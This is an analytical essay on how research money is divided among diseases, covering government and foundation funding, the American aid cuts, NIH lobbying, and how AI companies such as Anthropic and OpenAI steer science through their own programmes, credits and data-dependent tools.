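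Elected governments are accountable mainly to their own voters, so their accountability does little for tuberculosis patients in Nigeria. American health aid fell by 67%, more than $9 billion, between 2024 and 2025 (Think Global Health, 2025), and the people who lost most had no vote in the matter. A foundation that cares about these patients may serve them better than an elected government that doesn't, even though the foundation is unaccountable. Neither lets patients influence the agenda, but foundations could do so without losing their independence, for instance by including patients on the committees that choose grants.

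Fashion is harder to measure, but AI is an obvious candidate. Gates has promised that "all of our work" will take full advantage of it, and Pollard notes that Gates acknowledges a "potential bias" because of his remaining financial ties to the technology industry. The OpenAI Foundation describes its high-burden programme as an investment in applying AI and data to research. That description, taken literally, would exclude the final trial of a vaccine like M72, which mainly needs volunteers, clinics and five years of follow-up. But the Alzheimer's grants include trials of old treatments, which suggests that staff may interpret the rule loosely.

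Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, has warned against people "running around with a whole lot of hammers looking for nails". He points out that many African clinics lack internet access and some lack electricity. His own organisation has spent $170 million over four years on AI that screens people for tuberculosis, including in camps for Sudanese refugees in Chad, where there are no radiologists to interpret the scans. In that case the fund started from a health need, which AI happened to meet. Funders of the new programmes could usefully ask whether they would still support a project if the best method turned out not to involve AI.

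Crowding out occurs when a foundation's money leads other funders to withdraw, so that total funding hardly grows. It does not seem to explain the decline in NIH funding for tuberculosis, which fell for four years in a row, to $80 million below its 2019 peak, while Gates funding rose. A little over half of the NIH's reduction was in drug research, whereas the largest Gates increases were for vaccines and diagnostic tests. If American officials were relying on the foundation to replace their grants, the cuts and increases would probably match better. The American cuts also extended well beyond tuberculosis, to HIV and other diseases where the foundation was not expanding nearly as fast, which suggests that they came from domestic budget pressure.

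Crowding out is easier to see within the foundation's own budget. When the total is fixed, a large vaccine trial leaves less for everything else, and the diseases with the fewest other funders are the most vulnerable to cuts. Research on trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, received about $2.6 million a year in the decade before 2021. According to Impact Global Health's *G-FINDER 2024 Executive Summary* (2025), it received nothing from any funder by 2023, even though charitable spending on neglected diseases that year was the highest since 2008.

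## What governments choose to fund

Public money kept trachoma research going for years before it stopped. The European Commission gave a vaccine project an average of $1.7 million a year from 2017 to 2021. The NIH was then the only remaining funder and gave less than $0.2 million in 2022, according to Impact Global Health's *G-FINDER 2024* (2025).

Governments have reasons to pay for research that companies leave alone. A company that makes a basic discovery cannot capture its full value, because other people learn from it and build on it. Companies therefore do less basic research than would benefit society. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers gives this as the reason taxpayers fund most of the world's basic research. Governments can also wait decades for results.

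None of these reasons requires a government to care about other countries' diseases, since it could spend all the money on the biology of cancer. Its spending on diseases found abroad depends largely on how much its officials and voters value foreigners' health, and small differences in that weight matter a lot. Suppose a country's residents lose 1 million DALYs a year to disease E, and people abroad lose 50 million to disease F. If the diseases are equally tractable, and returns diminish as in the earlier examples, the best spending on each is proportional to the square of its weighted burden. If officials count a foreigner's year of healthy life as 2% of a resident's, the two diseases get equal money. If they count it as 1%, disease F gets 20% of the money, and if they count it as 0.1%, it gets about 0.25%.

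### Who pays, and for which diseases

Governments paid for 63% of the world's research on neglected diseases in 2023, or $2,622 million, their lowest share on record. The United States alone spent $1,968 million, three-quarters of what all governments spent and nearly half of the world total. It also spent the most relative to national income, at $7.07 per $100,000. Britain spent $2.61 per $100,000, down from $6.90 three years earlier, and India spent $2.46. India, a much poorer country, now spends slightly more in total than Britain, at $89 million against $88 million.

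Most of the American money for neglected diseases came through the NIH, which gave $1,827 million. The NIH spends around $50 billion a year on biomedical research (Cabral, Gardenghi et al., 2025, *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide*), so neglected diseases get less than 4% of its budget. Nearly half of that money seems to go to HIV, which also infects many Americans. Malaria does comparable harm worldwide but is rare in the United States, and it got $201 million.

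Other governments also tend to study the neglected diseases they have at home. Only two organisations reported funding scabies research in 2023, both of them in Australia, where the disease is common in Indigenous communities. Tuberculosis is widespread in India and South Africa. India's medical research council raised its funding for the disease by a third, and South Africa is the only country that spends at least 0.15% of its total research money on it, a target campaigners use to judge whether countries are paying their share.

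Research funded to serve a country's own interests can unintentionally help poor patients elsewhere. In the 1960s China began a secret military project to find a malaria drug for North Vietnamese soldiers, and it led to artemisinin, the basis of today's standard treatments. But military priorities can change abruptly. The American defence department gave $36 million to HIV vaccine research in 2021, $13 million in 2022 and nothing in 2023.

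National interest does not explain every funding choice. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut its malaria research funding from $4.4 million to $0.3 million in 2023, even though malaria was spreading in the southern United States.

Governments of poorer countries have the strongest interest in these diseases, but they would struggle to replace rich countries' funding because they have less money and spend little of it on clinical development. They put 57% of their funding into basic research and 6% into clinical development, compared with 18% and 26% for other funders. South Africa, a leading funder in Africa, spent about $133 million on health research over the decade to 2024, according to PATH, and a single large vaccine trial can cost several times that.

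### Money that stays at home

Between 2007 and 2023, 44 high-income countries put $71 billion into global health research, and about 90% of it went to domestic institutions such as universities and government agencies. Ravelo (2025), in *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions*, reports these figures from a study by Impact Global Health.

The rich countries were mainly studying diseases that affect poorer countries, with about 63% of the money going to neglected diseases and 33% to emerging infections. Patients in Malawi can benefit from malaria research done in Boston or Oxford, but the salaries, laboratories and experience stay in rich countries, and probably so does much of the choice about which questions to ask.

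Part of the reason is that universities in rich countries already have the staff to manage large public grants and a record of doing so. But donors' rules on eligibility, purchasing and reporting also favour them, and funding from the United States, Britain and the European Commission often requires or encourages a partner from a high-income country. Institutions without a record of managing grants struggle to win the funding they need to build one.

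The 90% figure may overstate the imbalance. The other 10% includes only money that goes directly to institutions in poorer countries, but a university in a rich country may pass part of its grant to partners abroad.

Advocates now argue for global health research by citing its domestic benefits. According to TB Alliance's *New Report Finds Investing in Global Health R&D Delivers Returns*, the gain from the $71 billion is $511 billion of economic growth and 643,000 jobs, all in high-income countries. Vanessa Candeias, who co-wrote the underlying study, told Ravelo that governments with shrinking aid budgets want evidence that their spending creates value at home.

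The argument that research creates jobs at home may persuade finance ministers, but it is a weak reason to study malaria in particular. Research on cancer or batteries also creates jobs for scientists, and might do more for domestic growth. The argument also gives governments a reason to keep the money at home. A better argument would point to discoveries that depended on studying a disease of poverty. The drug company GSK developed AS01, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response to a vaccine, for a malaria vaccine. AS01 is now used in vaccines against shingles and respiratory syncytial virus in rich countries.

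### The American cuts since 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration paused foreign aid and then cancelled more than 80% of the contracts of USAID, the American aid agency. Devex's *USAID cuts threaten global health research* lists a promising malaria vaccine among the projects at risk.

USAID was a fairly small funder of research. It probably spent about $60 million on neglected-disease research in 2023, around 3% of what the NIH spent. Its closure did more direct damage to prevention, treatment and the expertise researchers rely on than to research funding. USAID had supplied half of the CDC's money for malaria control, and without it the CDC dismantled its division of parasitic diseases and malaria. *U.S. Government Officials Discuss Efforts to Advance Global Health Priorities* (Davis, 2026) reports that Christopher Braden, a senior CDC official, called this one of his most painful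 management decisions. The CDC kept a core malaria group and moved some of the division's other work elsewhere, but lost many specialists.

Changes at the NIH matter more for research. In 2025 the NIH stopped issuing grants that included payments to foreign partners, known as subawards, while it prepared a new system for them. The freeze covered continuing grants as well as new ones, according to a letter to NIH leaders from GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research, and other organisations. Subawards are one of the ways American grants reach researchers abroad, such as when a university pays a Ugandan hospital to recruit patients for its study. The NIH also ended a network of research centres on emerging infections, which halted a study of dengue and Zika across the Americas and Asia, according to GHTC's *Innovation Interrupted*.

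In a less visible change that affected every field, the NIH began to set aside the full cost of some multi-year grants in the first year. Funding a five-year grant entirely from one year's budget leaves money for far fewer new grants. Congress's funding agreement for 2026 limits this practice and directs the NIH to make as many new awards as possible, according to *The Latest from Washington*, a bulletin from the American Society of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene.

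The best measure of the combined effect so far comes from tuberculosis research. Funding fell from $1.2 billion in 2023 to about $1 billion in 2025, according to Treatment Action Group's *2026 Report on TB Research Funding Trends* (2026). The report's 2023 total is higher than the $806 million in the G-FINDER survey, probably because it counts more kinds of research. Fifteen of the 20 largest funders gave less, and the number of funders fell from 194 to 139. Trials that relied on American money stopped for an average of seven and a half months, and researchers expect them to finish ten months late. At least five of these trials lost their South African sites. The advocacy group could not publish its yearly report in 2025 because it had also lost American funding.

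Foundations have made up part of the loss, and in 2025 they paid for half of all research on tuberculosis vaccines. One of them, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had said earlier that it did not plan to fill the gaps left by governments.

Other governments are not replacing the American money. Britain is cutting its aid to 0.3% of national income by 2027, and Germany plans further cuts to global health. Anderson reports that Veronika von Messling, a senior official at Germany's research ministry, called product development partnerships "an amazingly good deal" but warned that funders could no longer promise to keep every good one alive. Her ministry is dividing €50 million among five partnerships over six years, which gives each less than €2 million a year. The partnership that helped develop the new cure for sleeping sickness cut its research spending by 23% in 2025. These cuts make the earlier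 simulation's assumption that nobody would replace American public money look less pessimistic.

### What disease lobbies change at the NIH

Patients and their families can press their government to fund research on their disease. In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat (2015) studied how well this works, using data on lobbying and NIH funding for 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008.

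Lobbyists influence the NIH's budget for a disease mostly by persuading members of Congress to add a sentence to the report that accompanies a spending bill. These sentences, known as soft earmarks, urge the NIH to support research on the disease. The NIH seems to respond by inviting proposals on the topic. Hegde and Sampat found no link between soft earmarks and the grants that scientists propose on their own initiative, which make up more than two-thirds of the total. According to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding*, lobbying and earmarks together affected between 3% and 15% of the agency's new spending on rare diseases.

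Hegde and Sampat found that lobbying increased with the harm a disease caused, and that it was more likely to accompany changes in funding when scientists had made recent progress. They suggest that lobbyists may be giving officials useful information about where research could succeed. This is a more favourable view of lobbying than that of critics, who complain that it diverts money to whichever diseases have the best-organised supporters.

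This result covers competition among diseases with American supporters, not diseases whose patients are almost all abroad. A family in Ohio affected by cystic fibrosis can visit its senator, but a family in the Congo affected by sleeping sickness depends on charities and scientists to speak for it. Even if lobbying improves the choice among diseases with American supporters, it could draw money away from the others.

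### What it costs to move a scientist

Funding for research on a disease achieves little unless scientists are willing to work on it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how much money it takes to change what scientists study. The study used calls for proposals in which the NIH set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

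Myers first asked whether winning such a grant changes a scientist's work. Winners might differ from losers in ability, so Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their articles were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a single grant seems to shift a scientist's research only temporarily.

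Myers then put a price on the change. He measured distance by comparing each scientist's earlier publications with the aims of the call, so a specialist in addiction is close to a call on opioid treatments and far from one on brain tumours. Scientists are more likely to apply when a call offers more money and when it is closer to their existing work, so Myers could calculate how much money offsets a given distance. To use invented figures, if a scientist is equally likely to apply for $2 million to do familiar work and for $3 million to do work that is 10% further away, the extra distance costs $1 million.

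Myers estimates that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million in funding to change their research by 30%, a common size of change among applicants. That is much more than the NIH pays through any of its usual types of grant. At that rate, the $25 million spent worldwide on sleeping sickness research in 2023 would get about six scientists to make a 30% change, and a cancer biologist would probably have to make a larger one to study the disease.

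Myers also found that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. This is good news for a funder who wants progress on one disease, but it is weaker evidence about research as a whole, because those scientists would have done good work on something else. The cost may also be lower for other scientists, since the estimate describes established Americans. Someone starting a career has less to give up, which may be why newcomers did so well in malaria research when the NIH's budget grew. A scientist in Kenya who already works on parasites would not have to change fields.

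Myers points out that almost no public funder pays scientists just to retrain or to refocus their laboratories. Grants nearly always fund work meant to produce results, so a scientist who spends a year learning a new field has few results to report when the grant ends.

AI could lower the price, because scientists who change fields have to read an unfamiliar literature, learn new methods and write new software, and AI systems already help with all three. AI systems do not supply a secure laboratory for growing tuberculosis bacteria, a network of clinics in central Africa, or the track record in the field that reviewers look for. If learning accounted for half of the $4 million and AI halved that part, the price would fall to $3 million.

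Myers's estimate predates today's AI tools, so it cannot show whether scientists now need less money to change fields. The finding that scientists exploring new directions often ask ChatGPT what to investigate is suggestive, but it is only indirect evidence. Repeating Myers's calculation on calls issued since 2023 would test this directly. If AI has made it easier to change fields, the same amount of money should attract applicants whose past work is further from the call's topic.

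Making it cheaper to get scientists to change fields would not necessarily help neglected diseases. A foundation could draw cancer researchers into tuberculosis for less money, but a company could also draw tuberculosis researchers into obesity. The difficulty of switching makes it hard for small fields to recruit, but it also protects them from losing people. If switching became easier, research would follow money more closely, and the largest funders' preferences would matter more than they do now.

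### National programmes for AI in science

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 (U.S. Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, 2026). The Energy Department, which also maintains America's nuclear weapons, runs the mission. The department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists 26 problems as the mission's priorities.

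Nine of the programme's 26 challenge titles contain the word "nuclear". They cover cheaper reactors, weapons production and the tracing of radioactive material, among other topics. Other titles concern fusion, the electricity grid, critical minerals, microchips, data centres and quantum computing. No title mentions any disease, including diseases of poverty. Health appears in the text of one challenge as one of several areas that should benefit from better biotechnology, but that challenge is mainly about biofuels, chemicals and industrial production.

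American health research belongs to the NIH, so it would be unfair to read this as a judgment on the importance of malaria. But governments also steer research by deciding which department gets the largest AI programme. The justifications in the list mostly concern American energy, security and competitiveness. The buildings challenge, for example, is meant to make housing cheaper for Americans, and the minerals challenge is meant to reduce reliance on "adversarial nations".

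Some of what Genesis builds could also help with problems outside its list of challenges. One challenge is to develop laboratories that run experiments on their own, and another is to build AI models that predict how living things work from their genes. A tuberculosis researcher could use both if the department gave them access. Governments could require such access when they fund compute, but problems outside the list have no teams of their own and would probably have to wait for spare capacity.

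The British government's AI for science strategy, published in November 2025, concentrates on engineering biology, fusion energy, materials, medical research and quantum technologies, largely because Britain is already strong in them. In 2023, China's science ministry and its main funder of basic research began a programme that covers drug development, genetics, crop and livestock breeding, and new materials, along with basic sciences such as mathematics and physics. The European Commission's pilot programme, RAISE, began in November 2025 with €107 million and focuses more on sharing computing power, data and researchers than on particular problems.

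Britain and China give medicine more prominence than Genesis does, and "medical research" or "drug development" could include tuberculosis, but neither country has a disease of poverty among its headline priorities. Materials appear on the American, British and Chinese lists, and fusion and quantum technologies appear on both the American and British ones. Governments compete for industrial and military advantage in these fields, while work on sleeping sickness offers none of them such an advantage.

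Governments have shaped the direction of AI itself before. In *The direction of technical change in AI*, Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021) analysed every AI patent filed in the United States. Citation counts capture only a patent's immediate influence, so they measured each patent's place in all the possible chains of inventions that followed. Patents from government grants strongly influenced the path AI took, and patents that government agencies filed themselves influenced it even more.

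The influence was greatest in the technology's early years, as expected under path dependence, and weakened as commercial incentives took over. However, patents are an incomplete record of AI because researchers publish many of the most important methods in open papers and software. The study also predates the large language models that Genesis and similar programmes now use, most of which came from companies.

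## AI companies as funders of science

Companies built most of the large language models that scientists now use, and they decide which scientific problems those models work on at company expense. An AI company funds science when it runs its own model on a problem or gives researchers credits, which are prepaid use of the model. Either way, it uses compute that it could have sold.

A company may fund work on a problem because it is a hard test for the model, a solution would bring publicity, the answer is easy to check, the company's customers work in that field, or a solution would do a lot of good. A proof of a famous theorem offers a good test, good publicity and an answer that others can check. A malaria drug would do far more good, but it takes a decade to test, and few of the companies that buy AI models sell malaria drugs.

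### Anthropic's drug programmes

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would start discovering drugs itself and would work on neglected diseases. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, it meant diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and it planned to concentrate on the early research that comes before tests in people.

Anthropic said that the work fits its mission and that first-hand experience would help it build better models and tools for the drug industry. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) reports that executives also gave a commercial reason, which is that focusing on neglected diseases lets Anthropic avoid competing with its pharmaceutical customers. By October the company was describing its programmes mainly as a way to learn. Udinmwen's *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document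 review times by 89%* (2026) reports the company's statement that the best way to find what slows drug development is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs".

An AI company that wants to avoid competing with its customers has a self-interested reason to work on problems they neglect. Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie all use Claude, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*, and Anthropic could lose them as customers if it developed a rival to one of their best-selling drugs. This concern rules out some diseases but doesn't help Anthropic choose among the thousands that remain.

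Anthropic has backed the plan by buying the biotechnology company Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million, about six times what the world spent on research into sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis in 2023. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed in an interview for Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) that the company has also built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area.

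Anthropic bought a small firm, Mithril Medicine, in July 2026, and in October it named the first diseases it would work on. Mithril's two projects became Anthropic's first in-house drug programmes, according to 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026). They target LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy and alpha-dystroglycanopathy, two inherited childhood diseases that break the connection between muscle cells and the tissue around them. Mithril's idea is an antibody that binds the muscle cell with one arm and the surrounding tissue with the other, linking the two.

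Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, was its only full-time employee. He used Claude to manage contracts, data and experiments at 11 outside laboratories, and took the LAMA2 treatment from an idea to first results in mice in under 18 months. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one on the highest dose. If the highest-dose group also had eight mice, a difference in deaths at least this large would occur by chance about 28% of the time, so the strength measurements are better evidence than the deaths. Trials in people could start at the end of 2028 at the earliest, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*.

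### Few patients or poor patients

The muscular dystrophies are neglected because few people have them, whereas "neglected disease" in global health usually means a disease of the poor. The difference matters commercially because insurers will often pay very high prices for a rare-disease drug.

Investors had not entirely abandoned these two diseases. Atlas Venture, which invests in life-science companies for profit, had backed Mithril before Anthropic bought it. Rare diseases as a group also attract plenty of research, but much of it goes to rare cancers, and most of the more than 7,000 rare diseases probably have no drug in development. Children with those diseases may be as badly served as children with sleeping sickness.

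No work on a tropical disease seems to have followed the June announcement, though Anthropic has a vaccine partnership with the Gates Foundation. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) lists six partners in drug development. All are companies or investors, and the projects they have described are not for diseases of poverty. For example, Generate Biomedicines, which paused its antibody against covid-19, is adapting an immune-cell therapy to treat solid tumours, and Divergence Labs is working on food allergies.

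Some of what the partners learn would help with any disease. Enveda, another partner, tested Claude on 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. Claude flagged all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed, and the time people spent on the review fell from more than 25 hours to under three. A leishmaniasis drug needs the same kind of paperwork, and a non-profit developer with a small staff might gain more from this than a large company.

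Anthropic's stated reasons do not explain why it started with muscular dystrophy. A leishmaniasis programme would also teach it how drug development works and keep it out of its customers' main markets, and would fit its mission at least as well. One possible explanation is that Anthropic bought a firm that had already chosen its diseases. Another is that lessons from designing an antibody are more useful to its customers, many of whom make antibodies, than lessons from designing a cheap tablet for remote clinics. If the second explanation is right, the further projects that Tranbarger plans are likely to include more rare diseases and few tropical ones.

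### Four thousand mathematics problems

Mathematics gives an AI company much more freedom, because it needs no laboratory or volunteers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

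OpenAI chose which problems to give the model, but someone had to pose each one first, and mathematicians had almost certainly already published most of the 4,000 on the list. The list therefore reflects their tastes, including their neglect of topics they never stated as precise questions.

When an attempt costs little, a company hardly needs to choose among the questions on such a list. It gains from trying a problem whenever

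chance of success × value of a solution > cost of an attempt

Suppose an attempt to solve a problem has a 9% chance of success. If each attempt costs $50,000, a company gains only from trying problems whose solution is worth more than about $560,000 to it, including what it learns about its model and the attention it gets, so it will pick a few famous ones. If each attempt costs $500, the threshold falls to about $5,600, and the company can try nearly everything. Fame still makes a problem more attractive. On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a celebrated question about which optimisation problems computers can solve even approximately, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

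More than 3,600 problems were left after the cheap attempts failed, and OpenAI has to choose again among them because it cannot give them all long, expensive runs. An outsider would learn more about the company's preferences from which problems get those runs than from the original list.

Other people also do much of the work of checking the answers. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer verify the proof, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. That leaves roughly 400 papers for human readers. If each one takes an expert 20 hours, reading them all would take about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person. Mathematicians who do this have less time for their own questions, so a release that cost OpenAI little per problem can change what a field works on.

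Claude designed about 35,000 antibodies for Divergence Labs in roughly a month, with little human help. The company wants a drug that pulls IgE, the antibody behind food allergies, off immune cells. Early laboratory screening found three designs that bind to IgE and 20 that remove it from the cells. A model could produce designs like these for thousands of diseases, but a company can't test them all, so somebody would still have to choose which ones to test.

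### Free credits as grants

Anthropic also lets outside scientists propose the problems. In May 2025 it started its AI for Science programme, which offered researchers up to $20,000 in free credits over six months for projects it judged likely to have a high impact, mainly in biology. The company chose applicants based on their contributions to science, the potential impact of their research and how much AI could speed it up, according to BusinessGhana's *Anthropic launches a program to support scientific research*.

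That last criterion steers research even if the judges have no preference among diseases. Credits cannot buy trial volunteers or clinics, so a project held up by a shortage of either will score badly however much harm the disease does.

The programme has since grown, and Anthropic now supports science in several ways that leave it with different amounts of control.

| Support | What it provides | Who chooses the problem |
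|---|---|---|
| AI for Science, 2025 terms | Up to $20,000 in credits over six months | Scientists propose, Anthropic selects |
| Rare-disease grants, July 2026 | Up to $50,000 in credits over six months | Anthropic sets the topic and selects |
| Team plan for scientists, August 2026 | 10,000 seats for a year, free or at $15 a month | Each scientist |
| Genesis Mission, October 2026 | $150 million over three years | Mainly the US Energy Department |

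Applicants for AI for Science must be adults and have their employer's consent. Residents of nine countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Sudan, and of three Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine cannot apply. The residency restrictions probably exist for legal and security reasons, but they exclude scientists in Sudan, where leishmaniasis is common.

Anthropic picks the winners "in its sole discretion". It promises an objective evaluation in which the highest-scoring applications win, but the programme's rules don't mention outside reviewers. Public funders such as the NIH ask panels of independent scientists to judge proposals. Winners must let Anthropic use their names and pictures in advertising, worldwide and forever, and must take part in surveys and interviews about their work. The company gets publicity and information about what scientists need, in return for credits that may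 cost it much less than their face value. If running the model costs half of what customers pay, a $50,000 grant would cost Anthropic $25,000.

Every application also goes through a biosecurity assessment, which checks whether the project could speed up harmful uses of biology. This is sensible, since the same knowledge can help treat an infection or spread one, but it probably hinders research on some diseases more than others. A study of the tuberculosis bacterium is more likely to raise concerns than a study of a muscle protein, and most neglected diseases of the poor are infections. Anthropic offers exemptions for some biology projects that its safeguards would otherwise block, and how readily it does so could matter more to tuberculosis researchers than the size of the grants.

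The rare-disease grants come closest to an ordinary funder's call for proposals. Anthropic (2026) opened one track for basic research and another for young companies developing treatments. Researchers in the first track will publish their results for anyone to use through the Monarch Initiative, an international group that collects data on rare diseases.

The grants are too small to draw many scientists into a new field. Myers estimates that it takes about $4 million to change an established scientist's research by 30%, and that is 80 times the largest grant. Credits also cannot pay salaries or buy mice, so they are most useful to people who already have a laboratory, data and other funding for the same problem. They tend to speed up research that somebody else has chosen to fund, which makes them less likely to correct how research is divided among diseases.

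The 2026 expansions reach far more people. In August Anthropic widened the credits beyond biology, partly to ambitious projects that need a lot of compute, such as its own work on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. It also opened 10,000 subscriptions to scientists (Anthropic, *Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). Only people at academic and non-profit institutions qualify for the subscriptions, but they can use them for whatever they like.

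In October the company announced partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups, according to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). The programme had by then supported hundreds of projects in biology, medicine, physics, chemistry, climate science and mathematics. Working through foundations and scientific societies could give scientists more say over which projects receive support if the partners make the selection, although Anthropic would still choose the partners.

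Anthropic's *Partnerships* reports a $150 million commitment to the Genesis Mission, as much as 3,000 of the largest rare-disease grants combined. None of the programme's headline challenges is a disease.

### Who sets the questions

Anthropic responds to worries about its influence by saying that scientists are in charge and that "the field is setting the questions". The subscriptions support this claim well, but the rare-disease call does not, because Anthropic chose the topic. Its stated reason was to bring AI to areas that "might not emerge naturally through market forces". Anyone who thinks markets neglect some patients should welcome a company trying to act on that belief. Anthropic also admits that Claude cannot help where data are too scarce or too badly organised, and cannot solve problems such as patients' access to diagnosis.

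OpenAI makes a broader case for AI in medicine, noting that clinical trials take nearly seven and a half years on average and that cancer, heart disease, stroke, diabetes and other non-communicable diseases cause 74% of deaths worldwide. Here OpenAI measures need by deaths, whereas DALYs would give more weight to infections and newborn deaths. Drug companies also already compete to treat several of the diseases it names. The OpenAI Foundation's programme for high-burden diseases, which includes a test for market failure, is better aimed at the diseases the market neglects than this argument is.

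Investors will also influence which research AI companies fund. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its prospectus cited AI's potential to "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* presents drug discovery as part of the company's plan to show investors it can keep growing. Shareholders have little reason to object to a small programme on rare diseases that improves the product, but would have more reason to object to a large one on tropical diseases that never earned anything.

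Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern 'Thought Police' of AI Research*, argues that companies steer science with rewards rather than prohibitions. Corporate laboratories own the computing power and data, so academics go to them and end up working on projects that suit the companies. Companies can also keep data private and ask university partners to sign non-disclosure agreements. In the life sciences, Varma says, AI funding goes to drug discovery, while research on how proteins behave in ecosystems gets little.

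Varma's evidence is stronger on the growth of private research than on its effects. American federal spending on research fell from 1.86% of national income in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022, and companies now pay for over 70% of the country's research. But most of that decline came long before AI companies mattered, and 1964 was near the height of the space race. A company that spends more on its own products does not necessarily change what universities study. One reason to doubt that it does is that drug companies' response to Medicare's new customers did not spread to basic biomedical research.

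Dependence on computing is a better reason to worry, because it could affect basic research directly. A biologist whose university does not sell drugs may still need a model that only a few companies can build. Anthropic said that its partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute "position Claude at the center of scientific experimentation". Even if such a partnership does not change the freedom that the Howard Hughes institute gives its scientists, the company can alter the model, its price or its safeguards. The rules of its credit programme also allow it to suspend or cancel the programme at any time.

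Universities are also teaching students to rely on these tools. The Australian National University, one of four Australian institutions in Anthropic's programme, is building Claude into new computing courses, according to ANU. When free credits run out, a laboratory that has organised its work around them has to pay or rebuild its methods around another model. Wealthy laboratories can afford either, but a group studying leishmaniasis on a small grant might have to drop the part of its research that the credits made possible.

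## How AI tools favour problems with plentiful data

Even with unlimited free credits, a group studying leishmaniasis could get less from an AI model than a group studying cancer, because cancer researchers have far more data to feed into it. The argument about funders was based on the assumption that AI makes research cheaper for all problems equally. If AI cuts costs mainly where data are plentiful, it will redirect research even if funders' preferences stay the same.

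### Old budgets and new tools

Data are usually plentiful because somebody paid for them. For example, Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined by experiment, according to Mohnen and Gans (2026) in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. Each structure can take years and cost $100,000 or more. At $100,000 each, repeating the work would cost about $17 billion, four times what the world spends each year on research into neglected diseases.

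Laboratories mostly studied proteins that mattered for a disease or might make good drug targets, and they preferred ones that were easy to work with or resembled proteins they had already solved. The training data therefore reflect what laboratories and their funders cared about over several decades.

A change in funders' priorities takes a long time to show up in accumulated data. Suppose funders spend 100 units a year on collecting data for 30 years, 95 on diseases of the rich and 5 on diseases of the poor, and then split the money equally. After ten years of equal funding, the diseases of the poor have 650 of the 4,000 units of data, or 16%. After 30 years of equal funding, they have 27.5%. Economists call this path dependence, and here it persists through the data already collected.

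Catching up may be easier than the example suggests. Adding 500 units of data to 150 probably improves an AI model more than adding 500 to 2,850, so a modest dataset on a neglected disease might remove much of that disease's disadvantage. Some useful data also already exist but have not been published. Bisht and colleagues describe a machine-learning model that other researchers trained partly on chemists' failed and unpublished attempts to make crystals. The model chose conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. Records of failed drug tests against parasites could be similarly useful.

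Plentiful data can also influence which question a scientist asks. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and ignoring the rest. Their example is battery research, where AI systems can optimise how well a material conducts ions, but people still have to decide whether that matters more than how easy the material is to manufacture. In medicine, a laboratory can record how tightly thousands of molecules bind to a protein, but it is much harder to collect data on whether a remote clinic could store and use the resulting drug.

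### Topics in papers that use AI

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined whether topics had narrowed across 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves.

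The researchers trained a language model, BERT, on the titles and abstracts of papers from AI journals and conferences, then used it to find which of the remaining papers used AI. Human experts labelled a sample to check the model, which scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75% of the total.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first research project after 7.3 years rather than 8.7.

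To measure the spread of topics, Hao and colleagues used a second language model that placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers, and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest member. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers, which also bunched more tightly around a few topics. This narrowing appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

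The 4.63% figure compares the range of topics in AI papers with that in other papers, so it does not mean that science as a whole has lost a twentieth of its topics. As long as AI papers are under 1% of the total, the rest still cover the same topics as before. The difference would matter much more if nearly all research came to resemble today's AI papers, which is possible now that so many scientists use AI daily.

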